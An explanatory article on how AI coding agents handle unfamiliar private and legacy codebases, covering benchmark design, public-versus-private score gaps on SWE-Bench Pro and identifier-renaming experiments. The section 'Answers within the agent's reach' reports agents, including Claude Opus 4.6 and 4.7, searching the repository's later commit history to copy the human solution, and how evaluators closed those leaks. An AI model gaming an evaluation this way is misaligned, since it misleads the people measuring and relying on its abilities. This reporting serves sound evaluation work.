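# How AI coding agents behave on unfamiliar proprietary and legacy codebases

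## What makes a codebase unfamiliar to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that completes a programming task over many steps by reading a repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project), editing those files and running commands. The models behind these agents learned to program mostly from public code. But companies often want help with code that no outsider has seen, and some of it is decades old or follows conventions that only one company uses. How well an agent handles such code depends on what it can learn by reading the code and what it needs to know beforehand.

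### How an agent works on a repository

Every coding agent runs inside a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, context and limits on steps or cost. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the loop whether or not the message is accurate. That last message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", is the work report, the agent's own account of what it changed and checked.

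For a request such as "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical order of steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Agents vary a lot in how much of this they do. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classifies the actions in 143,209 agent runs. On 110 shared tasks, under the same generic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high increased its average from 31 actions to 54, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit from 12.7% to 66.8%. Two companies that license the same model but run it at different settings can therefore have agents that learn quite different amounts about a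 codebase before and after editing it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code can read the project's files, run any command the user could run, and look at recent changes in the version history. It also loads a context file, a document in the repository that describes local conventions, commands and structure for agents. What it reads has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose early instructions. Each new session starts with an empty conversation, so whatever an agent worked out about the codebase in an earlier session is lost unless the agent or a person saved it in a file.

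An agent can make up for not remembering a codebase by reading it, but this can take many more actions. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same bug from Django, a widely used Python web framework, once with the real names and once through a translation layer that replaced the project's file, class and function names with invented ones. With the real names, the agent went almost straight to the faulty file and finished in 37 actions. With the invented names, it listed directories, searched source and test files, built a small reproduction of the bug, and took 217 actions to reach the same patch. The harness stopped every run at 250 actions, so a slightly longer search would have produced no patch.

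### Five forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the code a model was trained on and the code it is used on, while the task stays the same. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, classify shifts by whether the code differs in programmer, time period, vocabulary, syntax patterns or programming language. For an agent working in a company, it is more useful to classify them by what the agent lacks. This gives five forms. A codebase with any of them is out-of-distribution to some degree, and many private codebases have several.

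Unseen content is code that was never in the training data, even if it is ordinary Python in an ordinary layout. A model can sometimes reproduce details of code it was trained on. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.2 the ID of a Django bug and a fragment of its description. Without opening the repository, the model named the right file and method and wrote out the condition the human fix had added. An agent working on a bug in a company's payroll service has to find the right file before it can fix the bug.

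A model may misuse local names and private interfaces even when it can see everything it needs. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two libraries too new for the models to have learned, as stand-ins for private ones. In one task, multiplying an array by a number, the prompt included documentation stating that at least one input must be of the library's own array type and naming the function that converts to it. The model skipped the conversion and the program crashed. Full documentation for every function needed raised the success rate of the large model DeepSeek-V3 on one of the two libraries only from 30% to 39%. These are old models, and they wrote each answer in a single attempt. An agent that runs its code can use the error message to try again, and *Learning from Execution* (2026) builds on this idea for private libraries.

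A codebase can also be unfamiliar because it is written in a rare or old language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 programming problems that the best models solved every time in Python or JavaScript and posed them in languages such as Brainfuck, which hobbyists invented as a puzzle and almost nobody uses. Success fell to between 0% and 11%. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported that coding agents get around the problem in four of the same languages by metaprogramming, which means writing a program that produces the program. Companies also have their own, less obscure languages. Meta writes much of its code in Hack, its own descendant of PHP, and SAP's business software uses the in-house language ABAP.

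Unusual build and test tools can make it harder for an agent to check its work. In a typical public Python project, one standard command runs the tests. Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, a very large repository that holds most of a company's code, and uses a distributed build system. To build a benchmark there, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (*REAP*, 2026) ran each test three times before the fix and counted only the third result, because early runs often failed while the system was still setting up. They also had to work around compilers and command-line tools that expire after 30 to 365 days. An agent that has only worked with standard test commands could mistake a set-up failure for a bug in its own change and start repairing code that works.

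The last form is requirements that nobody wrote down. Some gaps in a request are harmless because nearby code fills them. One Meta developer asked for a new type to be added wherever an existing one appeared, and pointed to another type as an example, which is enough for a careful reader of the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguishes ambiguity that can be resolved by studying the surrounding code from true underspecification, where the information is missing. At SAP, Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026) write in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* that "access is not knowledge", meaning that an agent may have every file and still lack the conventions, recent fixes and habits that people know but haven't written down. Suppose a billing system rounds every line of an invoice down to the cent because of a ruling fifteen years ago, and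 the engineer who knew this has left. The rounding code looks like a mistake, so an agent asked to tidy up the module may well change it.

### How benchmarks score an agent

Most evidence on coding agents comes as a resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes the hidden tests. The best-known source of tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes. The agent gets the bug report and the repository as it stood before the human fix (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's change. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the human fix and pass after it, check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix, check whether the agent broke something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

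The tests here serve as the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. A specification can also be an oracle, as can the output of the old system that a new one replaces. An oracle can wrongly reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another function name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were invalid. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass, which is one of the faults for which OpenAI later judged about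 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken. Jha and colleagues therefore treat passing tests as a necessary but insufficient sign of correctness.

The other weakness of these scores is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's code or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified draws on only twelve public repositories, and Django alone supplies nearly half the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave models small pieces of each bug report, without access to the code, and had human experts judge whether the answers contained details that were not in the prompt. Every model they tested recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. In response to contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Anthropic, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screens several public benchmarks for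 signs of memorised tasks and leaves those tasks out of its headline scores.

### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose an agent resolves 70% of tasks on public repositories and 45% on a company's own. The 25-point gap could have three different explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

One explanation is lost memorisation. On this account, memorisation inflated the public score, and 45% is closer to what the agent could do all along. If so, disguising a well-known repository should lower the score, but disguising tasks newer than the model should have no effect, because the model can't have memorised them. Chen and colleagues ran both tests. Their full set of disguises, which also reworded the bug reports and rearranged some of the code, cut resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. On 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini,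 that model resolved 17.27% both with and without the disguises. These results fit the memorisation explanation well, but the second test covered only one small model, which resolved 19 tasks, and a sample of that size could easily miss a drop of a few points.

The second explanation is that the model reads code in an unfamiliar form less well, whether or not it ever saw the answers. If so, the gap should persist on brand-new tasks and narrow when the agent gets more steps, a better search tool or a stronger model. The same experiment gives some evidence for this. On the new tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved as many disguised versions as original ones, but used 8% more actions and 22% more input text on the disguised versions. This evidence is not clean, because the increase was larger in old and popular repositories, which were probably in the model's training data even if these particular bugs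 were not.

The third is missing information or weak checks. No reader could have inferred the rounding rule in the billing example, and no test detected the agent's change to it. A skilled engineer new to the company would make the same mistake, and a better model would help little. Writing the rule down or adding a test should help. Weak checks can also make the measured gap smaller than the true one. An agent without good tests gets no error to correct, so it makes more wrong changes, but a benchmark with equally weak tests counts some of those changes as successes.

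These explanations are hard to separate because memorized information can make up for what a task description leaves out. Another Django task in SWE-bench Verified has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The same agent would fail on an equally vague request in a private codebase, and one could fairly blame either the vague request or the lack of memorized information. Comparing public and private scores cannot show which is responsible, so separating them requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

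### Silent and detectable failure

A resolve rate also doesn't show whether an agent's wrong changes are caught. In a detectable failure, a crash, a failed check or the agent's own report reveals the wrong change before anyone accepts it, so the failure wastes time but stays out of the product. A silent failure produces none of these signals before acceptance, and the wrong change goes into the product.

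A wrong change is silent relative to $C$, the set of checks a change goes through before acceptance, if it passes all of them. These checks include a reading of the work report. Adding a check can only shrink the set of silent failures. Because companies use different checks, the same change can be silent at one company and detectable at another.

Researchers use "silent" for different kinds of failure, which makes their numbers easy to misread. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, uses "silent semantic failure" for tasks on which an agent submits a patch in all five attempts and every patch fails the project's tests. An operator who checks only whether the agent finished will miss these failures, but anyone who runs the tests will see them. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, check whether each patch parses, whether it passes the available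 functional tests, whether a security scanner flags it, and whether a scoring rule rates it as exploitable. They call a patch that fails either of the first two checks an explicit failure, even though Mehta's silent failures include such patches. Their silent failures pass both, but a later check flags a vulnerability and a human reviewer confirms it.

In one of their cases, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker inject commands. It added a check on the length of the input, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current ones, but the same thing can happen with a stronger model if the tests include no malicious input.

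The five forms of shift probably differ in how often they lead to such failures. A wrong call to a private library usually crashes immediately. The corrected rounding in the billing system runs without errors and passes tests that use only whole-dollar amounts. Comparing new invoices with the old system's output would reveal the change.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the models' own signals, such as confidence, mostly failed to show when code was unfamiliar. A shift in syntax patterns cut accuracy on a classification task by 12.6% to 15.7%, yet every detector the researchers tried using such signals scored below 59% at telling shifted code from familiar code, where guessing scores 50%. The models were small and several years old, so the result may not apply to current agents. But a company that relies on its agent to flag unfamiliar code would want to test that ability first.

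## Comparisons of the same models on public and private code

The most direct way to measure how unfamiliar code affects an agent's performance is to give the same model tasks from public and private repositories and compare the resolve rates. The main source of such comparisons is SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI released in 2025. Every model with scores on both sets has done worse on the private tasks, by about 5 to 16 points in the four best-matched pairs of runs. But the two sets differ in more than privacy, and those other differences could account for a good part of the drop.

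### How SWE-Bench Pro divides its tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, split into three sets. The public set, which anyone can download, has 731 tasks from 11 public repositories. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other public repositories. Scale keeps these tasks secret to check later whether models have improved only on the published ones. The commercial set, which Scale also calls the private set, has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that belonged to startups. Scale bought some of this code, and some came from companies its employees had founded. It publishes scores on the private set but not the code.

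Each task comes from two consecutive commits, or saved versions, of a project. The agent starts from the older commit, and the newer one supplies the human solution and the tests. People then write a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of classes and functions. Engineers also build an environment in which the code and its tests run without further setup. The benchmark leaves out edits of 10 lines or fewer. The average human solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. When the benchmark came out, Scale highlighted a drop in scores from over 70% on SWE-bench Verified to about 23% on the public set. Both use public code, so the drop mostly reflects larger tasks and is almost no evidence of how agents perform on private code.

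This preparation limits which kinds of unfamiliarity the private set can test. The requirements list includes much of what a company would leave unwritten, and the ready-made environment removes most problems with build tools. The benchmark uses only common languages (Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript), and a startup's code is rarely old. The private set therefore mainly tests how agents handle unseen content and local names, so there is little reason to expect the same gap between public and private results on a bank's forty-year-old COBOL.

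The public repositories in SWE-Bench Pro may also be partly unfamiliar to the models. They use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, although it is still online. When OpenAI tested models for contamination in February 2026, it found some on SWE-Bench Pro, but less often than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. If models remember these projects less well than they remember Django, the measured gap is smaller than the gap between a famous public project and a private codebase.

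The held-out set could help separate two effects that the public-private comparison combines. A model that scores lower on the held-out set than on the public set has probably benefited from exposure to the published tasks. Any further drop from the held-out set to the private set would then have to come from the private code itself or from some other difference in the tasks. Scale does not plan to publish held-out scores on its leaderboards. Another benchmark, SWE-bench-secret, has the same limitation that the held-out set would have if used alone, because its tasks are secret but its repositories are public. It can show whether a model has memorised particular tasks, but it does not remove the advantage of familiarity with the surrounding project.

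### The measured gaps and their uncertainty

The first results came from models that are now old. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, reports that GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public set to 14.9% on the private set, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. (The original paper has GPT-5 at 23.3% on the public set.)

With only 276 private tasks, luck matters. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the chance that the sampled tasks happened to be easier or harder than typical. For a resolve rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the half-width of the interval is roughly

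$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GPT-5's private score therefore has an interval of ±4.2 points and its public score one of ±3.1. Because the two scores come from different tasks, their errors are independent, and the interval for the difference is

$$h_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{h_{\text{public}}^2 + h_{\text{private}}^2}.$$

GPT-5's score falls by 8.2 points (±5.2), which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Claude Opus 4.1's score falls by 4.9 points (±5.4), which is compatible with no gap.

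The later private scores are harder to trace. Scale AI's *Leaderboards* still listed a board for the private set in April 2026, but the October version of Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists none. The scores are still available in a copy by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Morph read them from Scale's private board on September 14, 2026. The public scores in Morph's copy match Scale's page, and the oldest private scores match the 2025 paper, which is some reason to trust the rest.

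Four models have scores on both sets from the same harness, mini-swe-agent. The last two columns below apply the formula above to Scale's intervals.

| Model | Public set | Private set | Fall in points | Range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 59.1% ±3.6 | 43.4% ±6.0 | 15.7 ±7.0 | 8.7 to 22.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ±3.6 | 44.7% ±6.1 | 10.3 ±7.0 | 3.3 to 17.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ±3.1 | 51.5% ±5.5 | 10.0 ±6.3 | 3.7 to 16.3 |
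| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ±3.6 | 47.1% ±6.1 | 4.8 ±7.1 | −2.3 to 11.9 |

Three of the four drops are larger than chance would easily produce. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be zero or as large as those for Meta's two Muse Spark models. The average drop is about 10 points. The four results are not independent, because every model attempted the same tasks, and if the private tasks happen to be hard, they would lower every model's score.

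The table is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 copes worse with private code than Claude Opus 4.6 does. GPT-5.4's score falls by 10.9 points more, with an interval of about ±9.9 if the two falls are treated as independent. That interval only just excludes zero, and these two models were compared because they had the largest and smallest of the four falls. On the private set itself, they are 3.7 points apart, well within the error. Morph advises companies with private code to choose a model by its private score, but the private set is too small to rank these models reliably.

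These intervals are also too narrow for the question a company would ask. They treat each task as a separate draw, whereas the tasks come in groups, and Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates range from under 10% in some repositories to over 50% in others. Someone who wants to know about private codebases in general has a sample of 18 of them. A standard correction multiplies each half-width by

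$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of tasks per repository and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between repositories. The public set has about 66 tasks per repository and the private set about 15. Nobody has published $\rho$ for this benchmark, but suppose it is 0.05, which is modest given how much repositories differ. GPT-5.4's fall then becomes 15.7 points, ±10.8, and that of Muse Spark 1.1 becomes 10.0, ±9.6. A gap probably exists, then, but its size is very uncertain.

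### Step limits and harnesses

Morph's table also pairs GPT-5's private score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%. The 27-point gap is about three times the loss that Scale AI reported, because the private score is from Scale's paper and the public score is from a later run with looser limits. Scale explained in October 2025 that it had limited each run for the paper to 50 turns and $2, where a turn is one reply from the model together with the result of its tool call. (The paper gives the limit as 200 turns.) Because this held the models back, Scale ran the public set again with 250 turns and no cost limit. The 41.8% comes from such a run, at high reasoning effort.

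In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, a fall of 8.5 points. Its public score later rose to 42.7% under the looser limits, while its listed private score stayed at 9.1%. Comparing those two scores gives a fall of 33.6 points, most of which comes from the looser limits rather than from the code being private. Scores also varied under the looser limits. An early version of the new leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, listed GPT-5 at 36.3%, 5.5 points below the later figure for the same model and effort setting.

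Models from late 2025 may have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the public set and 23.4% on the private set. Morph calls this 22.5-point drop the sharpest in its table, but Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 all have larger ones. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, gained 6 points on the public set and almost 24 on the private set. It seems more likely that the conditions of the private runs changed than that Anthropic made its model so much better at unfamiliar code between two neighbouring versions, since Scale also switched its harness from SWE-Agent to mini-swe-agent between those two entries. Scale may also have dropped some of the original 276 private tasks, because the intervals for three of the four private scores in the table above have the width that about 260 tasks would give.

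It is unclear how much the switch of harness affects the scores. Scale AI found the two harnesses comparable for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that finding covers only one model on public tasks. Other harnesses make a large difference. According to Morph, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's own harness and 41.0% on the public set in Scale's. This 15-point difference from the harness is as large as the largest fall in the table. The table omits Gemini 3.1 Pro because its public and private scores are listed under different harnesses. Scale Labs marks its public score of 46.1% as a mini-swe-agent run, whereas Morph's copy lists its private score of 32.2% as a run in the earlier harness.

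### Harder tasks and different languages

Even if the public and private runs were perfectly matched, the private tasks might simply be harder. Scale has offered two different explanations of its own result. Deng and colleagues write that the gap reflects "the greater complexity of enterprise codebases", while Scale Labs presents the private set as a more realistic test of how well models generalise to code they have not seen. If complexity is the cause, an equally complex public project would produce the same fall in performance, and a company with simple private code would have little to worry about.

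Telling them apart would require comparing public and private tasks of similar size. Scale Labs reports that scores drop as solutions involve more lines and files, so a modest difference in average size could produce a gap of several points. But Deng and colleagues did all their detailed analysis on the public set, to avoid leaking anything about the private code, and published no breakdown of the private tasks by size.

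The mix of languages raises the same problem. Models generally did better on Python and Go, where some resolved more than 30% of tasks, than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where rates ranged from almost nothing to over 30%. A model that resolves 30% of Python and Go tasks and 15% of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, wherever the code comes from, would score 22.5% on a public set split evenly between the two pairs. It would score 18.8% on a private set with only a quarter of its tasks in Python or Go. That drop of nearly 4 points is close to the one Claude Opus 4.1 showed in 2025, but it comes entirely from the language mix. Such a difference in mix is plausible because many startups write web applications in TypeScript.

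In an older Microsoft study, *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) tested language models on four tasks with the company's private code and with open-source code. They compared C# and C++ separately, so differences between the languages did not affect the results. Performance was nearly the same on public and private C# code, but significantly lower on private C++ code than on public C++ code. The researchers traced the C++ difference to identifiers, the names programmers give to variables, functions and types. In some cases, putting examples in the prompt recovered part of the loss.

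The models in that study are several generations old and did not work as agents, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Both bodies of code were private and came from the same company, yet the models had trouble with only one of them. This suggests that the difficulty depends on how far private code departs from public conventions. A C# program that relies on Microsoft's widely documented libraries may look much like any other C# program, whatever its licence. Renaming experiments, such as the one by Chen and colleagues on Django, can test this idea more directly because they change the names but not the task.

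### Answers within the agent's reach

A public score can also be too high because the agent finds the answer instead of working it out. The containers in which agents work on SWE-Bench Pro tasks still held the commits made after the agent's starting point. An agent could search the history for a function's name, find the commit that added it and read the human solution. According to Morph, a user of the mini-swe-agent harness reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report six days later. In May, the company Datacurve audited a sample of runs and marked Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as cheating in this way on more than 12% of tasks, but did not flag GPT-5.4.

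The leak's effect on the public-private gap depends on whether the private containers had the same flaw, which Scale has not said. If they were clean, and if Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed every public task on which it looked up the answer, its public score without the leak would be about 31%, well below its private score of 47.1%. That estimate is surely too low, because a model that can solve half the tasks would have solved many of those as well. But without the leak, the model might still have scored as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, or better. If Datacurve is right that GPT-5.4 did not use the history, the leak cannot explain that model's fall in score, which is the largest in the table.

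Public code has a second leak that private code lacks, because an agent with internet access can download the project's current version, which already contains the fix. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes how it closed both leaks in its own runs by hiding the real history, giving the agent a fresh one with a single commit, and blocking access to GitHub. It also warned that the official containers might still be open to the same tricks. Morph says the earlier harness, SWE-Agent, hid the history from the agent's file listings, while the Center for AI Safety found that it exposed the full history. Both can be true, since an agent can query the history by command without seeing the folder that holds it.

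### Faulty tasks

Some tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, and if one set has more of these tasks, that alone produces a gap in scores. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task, found two main causes. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for additional behaviour that the description did not ask for. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only the third bug but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

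OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark over 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. All three produced details they could only have learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern for valid usernames from only a task's ID. Scores on the benchmark cannot serve as the public half of a public-private comparison, because nobody knows how much they reflect memorization. OpenAI recommended the public set of SWE-Bench Pro instead.

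Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and this time OpenAI examined the whole public set of 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the set. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict or checked too little, and some descriptions were misleading or left out what the tests required. Morph mentions a case from a music server in which the written requirement specifies an empty value but the official test passes only if the value is "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

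OpenAI audited only the public set, and nobody outside Scale can check the private one. If the private set has more faulty tasks, a model could score lower on it even if it handles private code as well as public code. Suppose a model solves 70% of sound tasks in either set, but 15% of public tasks and 30% of private tasks reject every solution. It would score 59.5% on the public set and 49% on the private set, a gap of more than 10 points, which is about the average in the table above. These fault rates are arbitrary, and if the public set had more faults, they would hide a real gap. But the private set could plausibly have more, because public tasks come with discussions among users and maintainers that help the writers of a task description, while a small startup may have left much thinner records.

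Errors that affect both sets equally make the gap look smaller. Datacurve reported that the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of incorrect solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If those rates held in both sets, a model that truly solves a share $t$ of the tasks would score

$$s = 0.76\,t + 0.085\,(1-t) = 0.085 + 0.675\,t,$$

and a true gap of 15 points would appear as one of 10. The same formula caps the score of a perfect model at 76%, which the best models have passed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% in September 2026, in its developer's own harness.

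That score is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 10% of all tasks must pass at least two-thirds of the broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but the two reviews found that fault in only 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark. The reviewers may have been too severe, and strong models may guess what a strict test requires. Models may also have found the answer in the project's history or recalled the project from training, as GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter that a Django task never specified. Models can't recall private code in this way, so faulty tasks can widen the gap between public and private scores even if both sets contain the same share of them.

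Faults in the scoring software could also affect the two sets differently. Morph describes a correction, proposed in July 2026, to a 60-second time limit in a mode that runs the tests on the user's own machine. If a project's tests took longer, the software recorded the task as unresolved without showing an error, which would make any codebase with a slow test suite look harder than it is.

### Newer models on public and private code

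In September 2026 Scale released V2 of the public set, with 642 validated tasks, 89 fewer than before. Scale reports that the human solutions pass all 642. Agents now work offline, and their changes are graded in a fresh environment, which should close the two leaks described above. By October the best agents passed almost every task. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 50 (98%).

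A model that resolves 99% of large, multi-file tasks has no general difficulty with long changes, and many of the failures that Deng and colleagues catalogued in 2025, such as running out of context or botching tool calls, must have become rare on tasks of this kind. The scores don't show how much of this progress carries over to private code, because V2 covers only the public repositories. Its tasks also come from a set that has been online since 2025, so the newest models may have been trained on some of them.

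None of the three models has a score on Scale's private set, and neither does GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The best private result in Morph's copy is still Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5%. Running the newer models on those 276 tasks would be worthwhile because gaps are easier to measure at high scores. At a score of 95%, the confidence interval on 276 tasks is only ±2.6 points, so even a fall of 5 points from a public score of 99% would be detectable. A private score near 99% would be strong evidence that unseen startup code no longer poses a special problem. If a model scored 80%, researchers would need to examine the failed tasks closely to find out how many an engineer could have solved from the same description.

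A different private benchmark does cover one of these models. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other firms, involving work such as billing, tax calculation and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1, working in the Claude Code harness, led with 38.8%. The same model in the same harness scored 99.1% on V2, but the 60-point gap can't be attributed to private code alone, because the tasks differ in almost every respect. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks. Its 640 runs work out to eight attempts per task for each of eight configurations, and repeated attempts at the same task add little information about other tasks. Going from always failing one task to always solving it would raise the model's score by 10 points. Specific Labs says that agents on its tasks have to understand each company's own rules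 and ways of writing code, much of which Scale's writers spelled out for the agent in SWE-Bench Pro. Real-SWE is therefore closer to the work companies want done, but a low score could come from missing information as easily as from unfamiliar code.

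## Experiments that make familiar code unfamiliar

To find out why models do worse on private code, some researchers take a task that models can already do and change one thing about it, such as the names in the code or the programming language. When agents can search the repository and run code, changing the names lowers their scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 6 or 7 points. Models without tools can lose much more. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 solved almost no problems in an unusual programming language when it could only write out an answer, but almost all of them when it worked as an agent.

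### One function before and after renaming

Here is a function from an imaginary billing system. Another file sets the grace period to 10 days, the daily rate to 0.0005 and the maximum fee to 50.

```python
def late_fee(invoice, today):
    days = (today - invoice.due_date).days
    if days <= GRACE_DAYS:
        return 0
    return min(invoice.total * DAILY_RATE * days, MAX_FEE)
```

Renaming everything except Python's own names gives this:

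```python
def f1(a, b):
    c = (b - a.x4).days
    if c <= K1:
        return 0
    return min(a.x7 * K2 * c, K3)
```

Both versions behave identically, but the new one no longer mentions invoices, fees or a grace period. It is also harder to find. If a customer complains about a late fee, an agent can search the original codebase for "fee" and go straight to the function, but the same search finds nothing in the renamed codebase.

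An agent can recover much of the meaning. Python's own name `.days` shows that `b` and `a.x4` are dates. A caller that contains `a.x7 + f1(a, date.today())` shows that `b` is today's date and that the result is added to an amount. Running the function on an amount of 1,000 gives 0 after 10 days, 5.50 after 11 days and never more than 50. A good reader would guess that this is a late-payment charge and might call it `overdue_charge`, which is as useful as the real name. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tests how well models recover lost names as they see more of the surrounding program, and finds that more context does not always help. It also points out that scoring only exact matches gives no credit for plausible alternatives such as `overdue_charge`.

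The fee jumps from 0 to 5.50 on day 11 because the function also charges for the ten-day grace period. The company may want that, or it may be a bug, and you can't tell which from either version of the function. Renaming can therefore test what a model remembers and how well it reads code, but not how it handles requirements that nobody wrote down.

A misleading name can do more harm than a meaningless one. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) distinguishes meaningless names from names that suggest the wrong meaning, which can lead a reader to misread the code with confidence. If the function were called `early_discount`, an agent might subtract its result from a bill. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it rebuilt readable source from scrambled code. Old company code can easily contain such names,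 like a `send_fax` function that has sent emails for years.

### Renaming without tools

In most renaming experiments, the model sees a piece of code and answers once. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to summarise Python classes before and after renaming, and had GPT-4o score the summaries out of 100. GPT-4o's own score fell the most, from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell the least, from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names, but after renaming it described line by line how the code updated a grid.

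On short programs from coding competitions, the same renaming lowered scores by at most 5.6 points. Programmers in competitions mostly use one- or two-letter names anyway, and the algorithm often reveals what the code is for. A function that turns a string into a palindrome got the same description whatever names it used. Business code has fewer such clues, so the drop on the Python classes is probably the better guide to what happens when a company's names are meaningless. Most private code has meaningful names, though, even if no outsider has seen them.

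Le and colleagues also asked the models to predict a program's output, which in principle requires no knowledge of its purpose. On this task, they compared four kinds of renaming on 37 complex classes and 96 competition programs. With neutral placeholders such as `var1`, GPT-4o's accuracy on the classes fell from 76.6% to 70.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 81.1% to 83.4%. On the competition programs, all four models did worst with names made of near-identical characters, which lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 23.8 points. Misleading names lowered no model's accuracy by more than 5.5 points on those programs. This suggests that the models had more trouble telling names apart than doing without their meaning, but such near-identical names are rare in real code.

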